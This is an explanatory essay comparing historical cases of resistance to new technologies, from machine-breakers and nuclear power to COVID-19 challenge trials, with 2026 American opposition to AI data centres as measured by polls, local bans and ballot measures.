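In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then expose them to the disease. In an ordinary large trial, researchers have to wait for enough people to catch it naturally. Past abuses have made doctors wary of challenge trials. From 1954 to 1971, researchers infected mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York with hepatitis. Such scandals led Congress to pass a law in 1974 that created ethics review boards. The boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials, including some for malaria, cholera and typhoid.

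During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect participants. But according to The Wire Science, Imperial College London did not gain approval for the first COVID-19 challenge trial until February 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. The researchers infected a small group of healthy young adults to study the disease and did not test a vaccine. Rohrig and Eyal (2022) argue in *A new day for human challenge trials?* that the published results justify more such trials.

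AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates the harm caused by the delay. It assumes that a challenge trial could have started in July 2020, alongside the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and finished in two months instead of four. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States an estimated $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed an estimated 1.1 million to 1.4 million people there. Two months is 8% of that period, so finishing two months sooner would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only 20,000 lives. To cover the whole world, AI Impacts multiplies the money by four and the deaths by six to get $3 trillion to $7 trillion and 120,000 to 660,000 lives.

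The starting date undermines these figures. AI Impacts says that preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, though it could take as little as eight. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so even the fastest preparation would have ended in September. Results would have arrived in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced theirs. Skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick patients might have saved six months, but AI Impacts calls this very speculative.

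In Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, an infectious disease specialist points out that COVID-19 was so widespread that companies could run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. Factories also needed time to make enough doses. Ethical caution therefore probably did far less harm in 2020 than AI Impacts estimates, although a challenge trial could save more time in an outbreak that spread slowly.

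### Abandoned weapons and other unbuilt projects

Governments have given up military projects that officials once considered important. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose Verfassungsblog essay cites Tokugawa Japan, also lists many abandoned weapons. This table includes some reasons that he does not discuss.

| Project | What it would have done | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-powered missile | Fly at low level for very long distances | Ballistic missiles did the job better, and its exhaust was radioactive |
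| US nuclear-powered bomber | Stay in the air for days | High cost, heavy shielding and the risk of a crash |
| Excalibur | Destroy missiles with X-ray lasers driven by a nuclear explosion | Tests did not show that it would work |
| Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb | Explode with 670,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb | It had no plausible military use |
| "Death dust" | Contaminate land with radioactive material | Nuclear bombs were more useful |
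| US cloud seeding in the Vietnam War | Lengthen the rainy season over enemy supply routes | Newspapers exposed it, and a treaty banned such methods in 1977 |

Maas warns that any such list is probably too short. Historians remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but they may mention a project that nobody built only in a footnote. Scholars may also assume that a government dropped an idea because it was impractical, when in fact officials feared the risks or the public reaction. People who judge by the famous cases will underestimate how often governments hold back.

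A list of cases of restraint can also be too broad. Maas accepts that some governments dropped projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and most of the projects in the table fit that description. Giving up a technology is restraint only if there was a reason to want it. Some of his other examples don't qualify either. He includes the flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. He also counts as abandoned Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary.

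Between 31 and 38 countries have considered or started a programme to build nuclear weapons, and most gave up, even though the technology works. Sweden gave up in the 1960s after years of research, partly because of moral objections but also because of cost and the expectation of American protection. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because of pressure from the United States.

Giving up a weapon also leaves other countries free to build it. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered missile in 1964, and in October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres.

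### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. AI Impacts considers this the best example of a government doing in secret what most people would condemn. From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

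The convention had no inspectors, so other governments had to rely on intelligence. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

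The Soviet case complicates Maas's point about missing records, because secrecy can hide projects that never stopped as well as those that were abandoned. In 1985, a historian relying on public documents could have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons.

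## What separates resistance that worked from resistance that failed?

The ban on biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union partly because laboratories are easy to hide. A railway is hard to hide, and Shen Baozhen was able to have his torn up as soon as the last payment was made. The table below compares the main cases on visibility and other conditions that might explain why some resistance lasted for generations and some only months. Many entries are judgements, especially those on how much rivals gained.

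| Case | Who resisted | Easy to see and police? | Did rivals gain by adopting? | Substitutes | Who could profit | How long it lasted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English textile machines | Knitters, croppers, weavers | Yes, but the state protected them | Yes, quickly | Hand work, at higher cost | Mill owners | A few years to a generation | Delay |
| Threshing machines in southern England | Farm labourers | Yes | A little | Cheap winter labour | Farmers, modestly | At least a generation | Delay |
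| Automation in US East and Gulf ports | Dockworkers' union | Yes | Yes | Cranes with drivers | Port operators | Contract runs to 2030 | Delay and redirection |
| Newer guns in Tokugawa Japan | Shoguns | Partly | Not before 1853 | Matchlocks | Gunsmiths | About two centuries | Delay, perhaps due to peace |
| Ottoman printing in Arabic script | Perhaps copyists and religious scholars | Yes | Yes, slowly | Manuscripts | Printers, if they found readers | Over two centuries | Delay, of disputed cause |
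| Woosung railway | Officials, some villagers | Yes | Yes | Boats and carts | A foreign firm, then the state | 21 years | Delay |
| Telephones in Amish homes | Church members | Yes, before mobile phones | Hardly | Shared telephones | Amish businesses | Over a century | Confinement and redirection |
| Nuclear power | Protesters, voters, regulators | Yes | A little | Coal, gas, hydropower | Power companies, but not from cleaner air | Decades | Confinement and delay |
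| GM crops in Europe | Shoppers, campaigners, governments | Fairly | Yes, moderately | Conventional crops | Seed companies, farmers | Since 1998 | Confinement and redirection |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists | Fairly, with few laboratories | Hardly, in so short a time | Other experiments | Almost nobody yet | Seven months | Delay |
| Human cloning | The public, scientists, governments | Partly | No | Donated eggs or sperm | A few clinics | Since 1997 | Halt so far |
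| Edited babies | Scientists, governments | Partly | Hardly | Embryo selection | Startups | No known births since 2019 | Delay so far |
| Solar geoengineering | Climate scientists, campaigners | Yes, at full scale | A little | Emission cuts, sea walls | Nobody could capture most of the benefit | Decades | Delay so far |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Doctors, ethics boards | Yes | Hardly | Ordinary trials | Vaccine makers, a little | Months | Delay |
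| Soviet biological weapons | Other treaty members | No | Soviet leaders thought so | Nuclear weapons | Nobody, commercially | Never took hold | None in the Soviet Union |

Every row has some substitute, even where resistance soon collapsed, so the substitute's quality and price matter more than whether one existed. Germany could replace its reactors for a few billion euros a year. A Yorkshire clothier who kept to hand shears had to compete with neighbours who finished their cloth for less.

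When a technology is easy to find, that helps whichever side has the power to punish. The Luddites easily found shearing frames, but soldiers could guard the mills that housed them. Resistance usually lasted longest where rivals gained little by adopting the technology. Ottoman resistance to printing and European resistance to GM crops fit this pattern less well, perhaps because printing made a society richer only over generations and Europe can import the soya it does not grow.

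### Competition between states

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss other people's arguments, but in 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that could make a version of it true. Societies can choose whatever technologies they like, but a society whose choices leave it poorer or weaker may lose a war, lose influence or have to copy its rivals. Military and economic competition therefore narrows the range of technologies that survive.

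Dafoe argues that whether choice or competition seems to determine what happens depends on the scale of the study. A historian of one Amish district over ten years will find people making decisions, while a historian of many states over two centuries will find rivals becoming more alike. Resistance is also easier when competitive pressure is weak. If a technology adds one percentage point to annual growth, a country that adopts it will be about 64% richer after fifty years than an otherwise identical country that refuses. If it adds a tenth of a point, the difference is only 5%, which a country might accept to keep its way of life.

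Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related theory on the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They expected governments to do more to promote new technology when power was spread among many states, because each then had more to fear from the others. They measured the concentration of power on an index from 0, where all states are equally powerful, to 1, where one state has all the power. When the index fell from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, fast enough to double in roughly twelve years instead of sixteen.

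Changes in the index also came before changes in adoption, not the reverse, which is consistent with competition as the cause but does not prove it. The effect was about 20% larger excluding televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country resist its enemies.

Sweden's parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War began in October 1853, parliament agreed to invest heavily, although nobody had attacked Sweden. Politicians had known for some time that railways could carry troops, but now they were more worried about defence.

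However, Milner and Solstad studied technologies that many countries had adopted. Their results show that competition speeds up the spread of such technologies, but provide little evidence about whether competition would overcome resistance strong enough to keep a technology rare.

Governments also do not always respond well to a foreign threat. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) examines why Meiji Japan, the state that replaced the shogunate, modernised its government while Qing China failed to, and argues that states differ in their ability to adopt the best practices of others. In France in 1789, rivalry with Britain gave officials a reason to want machines but no means of controlling the crowds that broke them.

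### Who expects to lose

By Milner and Solstad's account, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that workers and owners whose skills or equipment suit only the old technology are acting rationally when they fight its replacement. They would lose in the market, so they turn to law, politics or violence. If they capture the government, they can slow or stop technological change. Mokyr thinks this explains why no country has stayed highly inventive for long.

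He also thinks political division can break their hold, because a government that protects an old trade may fall behind its neighbours. An imperial ban on the ribbon loom, for example, could not stop merchants in Basel from using it. But division helps only if the parts can compete, and in Japan the shoguns kept the lords from starting an arms race.

Mokyr's theory explains the machine-breakers and the dockworkers better than it explains European shoppers, who had no investment in conventional maize. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who taught at Harvard, argued more broadly that people may resist because they expect to lose an identity or a way of life as well as an income. In his view, resistance is strongest when people expect a few to benefit and many to bear the risks. This fits GM crops well, because the early varieties helped seed companies and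 farmers but offered shoppers little.

In one of Juma's cases, American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and many states banned makers from colouring it yellow. Companies sold white margarine with a packet of dye, which families mixed in at home. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, but Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its colour ban until 1967. The farmers changed how margarine was sold for decades because inspectors could easily spot yellow margarine and shoppers could buy butter instead.

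Expected loss predicts who will resist better than it predicts who will win. The croppers and the American dockworkers both feared for their jobs, but the dockworkers could legally close about three dozen ports. Expected loss also cannot explain the pause in recombinant DNA research, because the biologists who called for it were delaying work that would have benefited their own careers. And people who stand to lose do not always resist. Few parents whose children might have benefited from Golden Rice had any way to oppose the campaign against it.

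### Norms, scientists and accidents

Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from AI Impacts' studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials. He attributes much of the success of resistance to social norms, especially when enforceable rules support them. He suspects that Pfizer would have lost its standing among doctors, and perhaps gone out of business, if it had infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators. But norms vary between countries, as the different outcomes for nuclear power in France and Italy show, and they are hard to steer. Much of the public, for example, took Chernobyl as an argument against having any reactors, although it was a strong argument for designing them responsibly.

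Korzekwa thinks scientists have unusual influence while a technology is new, because politicians and the public defer to what they believe is the scientific view. Scientific fields are small, so one prestigious member can change what the others consider acceptable, as Paul Crutzen did when he broke the taboo on publishing about geoengineering. Their members also work across borders, where one country's laws don't apply. The pauses on recombinant DNA and mirror life support this, although He Jiankui showed that a single scientist can ignore the rest.

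Accidents and scandals can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Korzekwa suggests that such events may change a technology's future, but also that people who already oppose the technology may use them as arguments. The Swedish study of Chernobyl fallout is evidence that accidents do affect opinion.

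Korzekwa also thinks that regulators' fear of blame lets them hold out against a technology even when refusing it costs society billions.

He doubts these lessons mainly because it is unclear who was really tempted. The value at stake ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but the part that any one company or government could have captured may have been closer to $10 billion. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which people would not have paid a power company for. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra by finishing their trials two months earlier. AI Impacts does identify some private gains, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials. But if no company or government could have captured most of the value, the norms against these technologies had less temptation to overcome than the totals suggest.

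The table gives some support to this doubt. Mill owners could keep much of the profit from their machines, and they defeated the croppers within a few years. GM crops are the best evidence against it, because seed companies had an obvious way to make money in Europe but still could not sell there.

### Is technology inevitable?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological efforts continue (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*). Another wording on EA Forum covers only "important basic capabilities", which is easier to defend because people can get the same capability in different ways. For example, a country that closes its nuclear reactors may still get plentiful electricity from the sun.

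In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) explains why one country's refusal has not stopped technology in the past. Other countries kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade the one that refused or force it to change, as Perry's squadron forced Japan to open its ports. A "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would be the exception because it would have no outside competitor. Bostrom also asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they mean never, or only not in the next fifty, two hundred or ten thousand years.

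No case in the table can refute a conjecture with no deadline, and such a conjecture gives little idea of how long resistance might last. Suppose each country capable of building a forbidden technology has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. If only one country is capable, the average wait is 100 years. If twenty are capable and they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is about 18% a year, and the average wait falls to five or six years. The technology eventually arrives in both examples, but in the first, most people alive today would never see it. Real countries don't decide independently, since a breach by one may encourage the others and a shared norm may restrain them all.

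*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes further than Bostrom. It argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now, and compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it. The three writers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

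Inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to make aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Isolated societies also developed similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

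Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's refusal would usually make little difference, but not what would happen if almost everyone capable of the work refused, because Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium and nobody had banned it. Societies also differ in the technologies they develop. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but didn't build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them, and the Incas kept their empire's records on knotted cords.

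Barnett and colleagues accept that public opposition nearly ended the growth of nuclear power in America, but say this was easy because other fuels worked about as well. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to control printing, Britain failed to stop the export of industrial machinery, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

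Nuclear weapons are a mixed case, since only nine countries have them and most of those that considered a programme gave up. Britain used its machines but wanted to keep them from competitors, and the American government used strong encryption itself, so neither is an example of a society refusing a technology.

Once the exceptions are removed, Barnett and colleagues are claiming that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is close to Dafoe's theory, and it may be right. But the table has no case in which most of the world's powerful states were determined to resist such a technology, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, which would be valuable if the speed of change were itself the danger.

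*Can a technology really be stopped?* takes existing regulation as proof that people can hold technology back when they want to. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on developing superhuman AI. They note that private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. The United States also restricts new drugs, housing, childcare and pest control, and every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think many of these rules do more harm than good.

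These examples show that governments can slow an industry, but regulated industries such as hairdressing still operate in the United States. Most of the rules also apply within one country and don't give its rivals much of an advantage. Uranium is a stronger example because many governments cooperate to control it, although some countries have still enriched it for weapons. The supplement responds to pessimists by arguing that people don't yet understand the danger and would act differently if they did. That may be true, but past cases can't show whether it is.

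In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues for differential development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. The history of GM crops partly supports him, because public resistance led companies to concentrate on feed and cotton instead of bread wheat. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually, because a safety measure is more useful if it exists before the machine it is meant to control.

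### Did blocking change go badly?

Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some large region for a time, and that this has on average gone "quite badly" for the region. He would therefore resist a new change only if he had specific reasons to think it unusually dangerous. He gives no data or list of cases to support his claim about the average outcome.

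China's slow adoption of railways fits his claim, as does Germany's decision to close its reactors while still burning coal. The Amish are an exception, but they are a small group inside a large country. The effects of resistance are also hard to separate from the conditions that produced it. China lacked money for railways as well as official support, and might have remained poor even if Shen Baozhen had kept the line to Woosung. Comparing regions also leaves out changes that resistance stopped everywhere, because no region adopted them, so it would miss a disaster that a worldwide ban prevented.

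Hanson adds that nobody has seen a committee make people wait until a change seemed good and then allow it. He says committees have typically blocked change indefinitely. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is a partial counterexample. The experiments resumed once scientists had agreed on precautions, but the pause was short and voluntary. Hanson has in mind a global pause, and he fears the power a committee would need to enforce one.

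### Why there is no success rate

Only one of the table's fifteen rows records a halt, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often resistance works, because the table includes only cases that someone remembered, and people remember some outcomes better than others. Suppose people resisted 100 technologies and stopped 40 of them. If historians recorded half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they would know of 30 failures and 4 successes, and would estimate a success rate of 12% instead of 40%. A researcher looking for examples of restraint might instead find half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. She would then have 20 successes and 6 failures, and would estimate a rate of 77%. Matthijs Maas was probably right that abandoned weapons are easy to overlook, but nobody knows how many there are.

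The total also depends on what counts as a case. Resistance to nuclear power could count as one partial failure, because reactors still run in many countries, or as a success in Austria and Italy and a failure in France. Those countries did not decide independently, since Chernobyl influenced many of them at once. Counting each country separately would therefore add less evidence than the larger sample suggests.

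Even a complete list of cases would not show why people did without a technology. Danger, disgust and lack of demand all discouraged human cloning, and southern English farmers had cheap labour as well as reasons to fear another riot. If a technology would have gone unused without resistance, then resistance did not stop it. The Swedish fallout allowed a researcher to compare similar places that differed mainly in one cause, but most cases offer no such comparison.

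## How strong is resistance to AI today?

Resistance to AI is too recent to judge by its outcome, but polls have measured how many people object and why, and researchers can count the votes campaigners have won and the building projects they have stopped. In the United States, opponents had their clearest successes of 2026 against data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) counts more than 3,000 in operation in February and at least 1,500 in development.

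### What people think of AI

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the trend in their answers.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
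| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 figures come from 3,488 adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). Almost all of the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time people first tried ChatGPT. It has stayed level since, although AI has become far more capable.

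People who worry about AI may still want it, perhaps with stricter rules. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the same survey of 1,320 adults, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 18% expected a positive one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life in which more people expected benefit than harm.

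Americans worry more about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In 2025, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans. Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did. In 2024 it asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed that they do, compared with 39% in the United States.

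Ipsos polls online, and the people it reaches in China are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain fully, so Chinese leaders are likely to face less public pressure than American leaders to hold AI back.

### Data centres nearby

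Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area to support AI (48% strongly), and 27% were in favour. Gallup's monthly telephone polls usually reach about 1,000 adults. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, so Americans now seem more willing to live near a reactor than near a data centre. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

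In February and March, the Annenberg survey found only 49% opposed to a data centre, a lower share than Gallup found. The main reason for the difference is probably that Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed one. Among those who took a side, 70% were against, which is close to Gallup's 72%. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61% of everyone surveyed and 81% of those who took a side. Views of AI itself did not change over those months.

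The largest survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), covered 10,548 adults in July and August. Sixty per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable with a new data centre in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54%, partly because the share who had never heard of data centres fell from 25% to 12%. Among people who had heard of them, the share who thought this rose from 52% to 61%.

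Opinions formed so quickly could change again. In a June CBS News poll, few people claimed to know a lot about data centres (*More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

### Blocked and delayed projects

The figures usually cited for what opponents have achieved come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI risk research company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $156 billion.

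The $130 billion includes delayed projects that may still go ahead, though many headlines describe all of it as blocked. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. If the same proportions applied to the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion, but the proportions may have changed. These figures are also planned spending, and a company that loses in one county can apply in another. Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, reports that local opposition was only part of the reason for these delays and cancellations. The 75 projects equal about 5% of the number in development, and their effect on the pace of AI depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere.

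The number of opposition groups has grown even faster. Data Center Watch's earlier report found 142 groups in 24 states. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), there were 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 in March 2026, spread across 49 states. Some commentators on the energy industry say national environmental funders are paying for groups that look spontaneous. That may be true of some groups, but outside money would not make local complaints false.

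In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, and the council unanimously removed a small data centre from its plans less than two weeks after the project became public. In Coweta County, Georgia, more than 8,000 people joined a Facebook group against a data centre of 4.9 million square feet, but the county board approved it three to two, and the opponents have gone to court.

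### Bans and pauses

By July 2026 more than 300 cities, towns and counties had banned data centres or paused their construction, according to a count by The Information that Shah cites. One was Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, which decided by a vote. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide pause, which stops state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature had passed a pause that spring for sites of 20 megawatts or more, but that the bill still needed the governor's signature.

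Texas followed in August. Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, said it would stop issuing permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic system. Oregon has also paused certain permits.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centre construction. A narrower bill has advanced further. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for the electricity grid improvements they need. This would redirect construction rather than delay it everywhere.

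### The November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers count up to 47, partly because they differ in what they include.

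Many of the measures were milder than a ban. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claims in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its text counts at least six places that did. These examples come from that article, the National Law Review and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

| Place | What voters approved |
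|---|---|
| Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | A complete ban, with 76% and 77% in favour |
| A community in Kansas | A ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day |
| Several Midwestern communities | A limit on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts |
| Some other communities | A short pause, in some cases 180 days |

The margins were large, but few people voted on the measures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in midterm elections. The places that voted were also unlikely to be typical, since residents had started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

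Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas matters most for the industry because it has about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor.

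CBS's exit poll also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but *2026 United States elections* explains that the main networks now share a single survey, so this is not independent confirmation. Voters who call an issue a major factor may also have chosen their candidate for other reasons. In a pre-election Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

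### Bills and water, or AI itself?

In April Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their views in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that the centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining objections were about AI.

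The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked why people oppose data centers. Environmental damage was the most common reason (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its makers (13%), and utility bills (10%). On these figures, people who object to AI itself are a minority of opponents, though they outnumber those who mainly worry about their bills.

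Such answers may understate distrust of AI. A council can refuse a building more easily over noise or water use than over its members' dislike of chatbots, so campaigners have a reason to lead with noise and water. One case in Holyoke, Massachusetts, suggests that opposition can persist even when the practical objections are weak. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* reports that a developer proposed a small data centre there that, on paper, would have had little effect on electricity prices or the environment. The city banned data centres anyway. One speaker at a council meeting said they power "the things in society that are breaking us apart".

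The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that Americans oppose data centres because they resist any large construction near their homes, including solar farms and apartment buildings. This explains a good deal, including why heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as much as people who never use it (60% and 64% in the Annenberg survey). But it doesn't explain the finding in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

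The Annenberg survey and the exit poll can both be right. Dislike of AI may make a person more likely to oppose a data centre, but it cannot explain the rise in opposition during 2026, because dislike of AI did not rise. More people had heard of data centres, more communities faced plans for one, and politicians in both parties had begun to criticise them.

Some of this opposition would probably end if developers paid for their own power and used less water, so that part isn't cultural resistance in the strict sense. Objections to AI would remain, and so might those of people like Laura Beth, who founded the Facebook group in Coweta County. She had moved there to escape development, and told Shah that the worst she had expected behind her house was a subdivision. She was defending a way of life that a large enough warehouse would also have threatened.

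### Strikes, faith and petitions

Workers have won some limits on AI by contract. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new agreement stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI or crediting AI as a writer. Actors struck the same year and won the right to consent and be paid when studios make digital copies of them. Video game performers won similar protection in 2025 after striking for almost a year. Like the American dockworkers, these unions could stop an industry's work, and they mostly settled for control over how employers use the technology.

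Other creative workers have no such contract. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. Writers have lost book deals on suspicion of using it. AI-text detectors can be wrong, and they tend to misjudge people who are not writing in their first language, so enforcing the norm against using AI has also hurt innocent people.

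Religious leaders have mostly asked for limits on AI. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note stating that AI should serve human intelligence and not replace it. Leo XIV, who became pope that May, told the cardinals he had chosen his name partly because of AI. He compared AI to the industrial revolution, which Leo XIII had addressed in a letter on the rights of workers.

Few of these campaigns try to stop companies from making AI more capable. One that does is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous technologies. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and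 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute has an interest in that result, but this is one of the few poll questions about developing AI rather than about a building or a product.

Petitions take little effort to sign and are easy to ignore. Employees of AI companies, who issued their own letter in July 2026, have more leverage than most petition signers because their employers depend on them. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments held partly because the biologists who would have done them supported it.

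A few opponents have turned to violence. Luccioni and LaCroix mention an attack on a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalism at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and describe both as damage to property. Far more people have protested peacefully. On 18 July 2026 there were 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 American states.

Resistance to data centres has spread beyond the United States. Luccioni and LaCroix list protests in India, Britain and France, and a temporary halt to construction in Thailand. Thais were among the most favourable to AI in the 2024 Ipsos survey, which again suggests that people can welcome the technology and still oppose data centres.

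### Support, money and use

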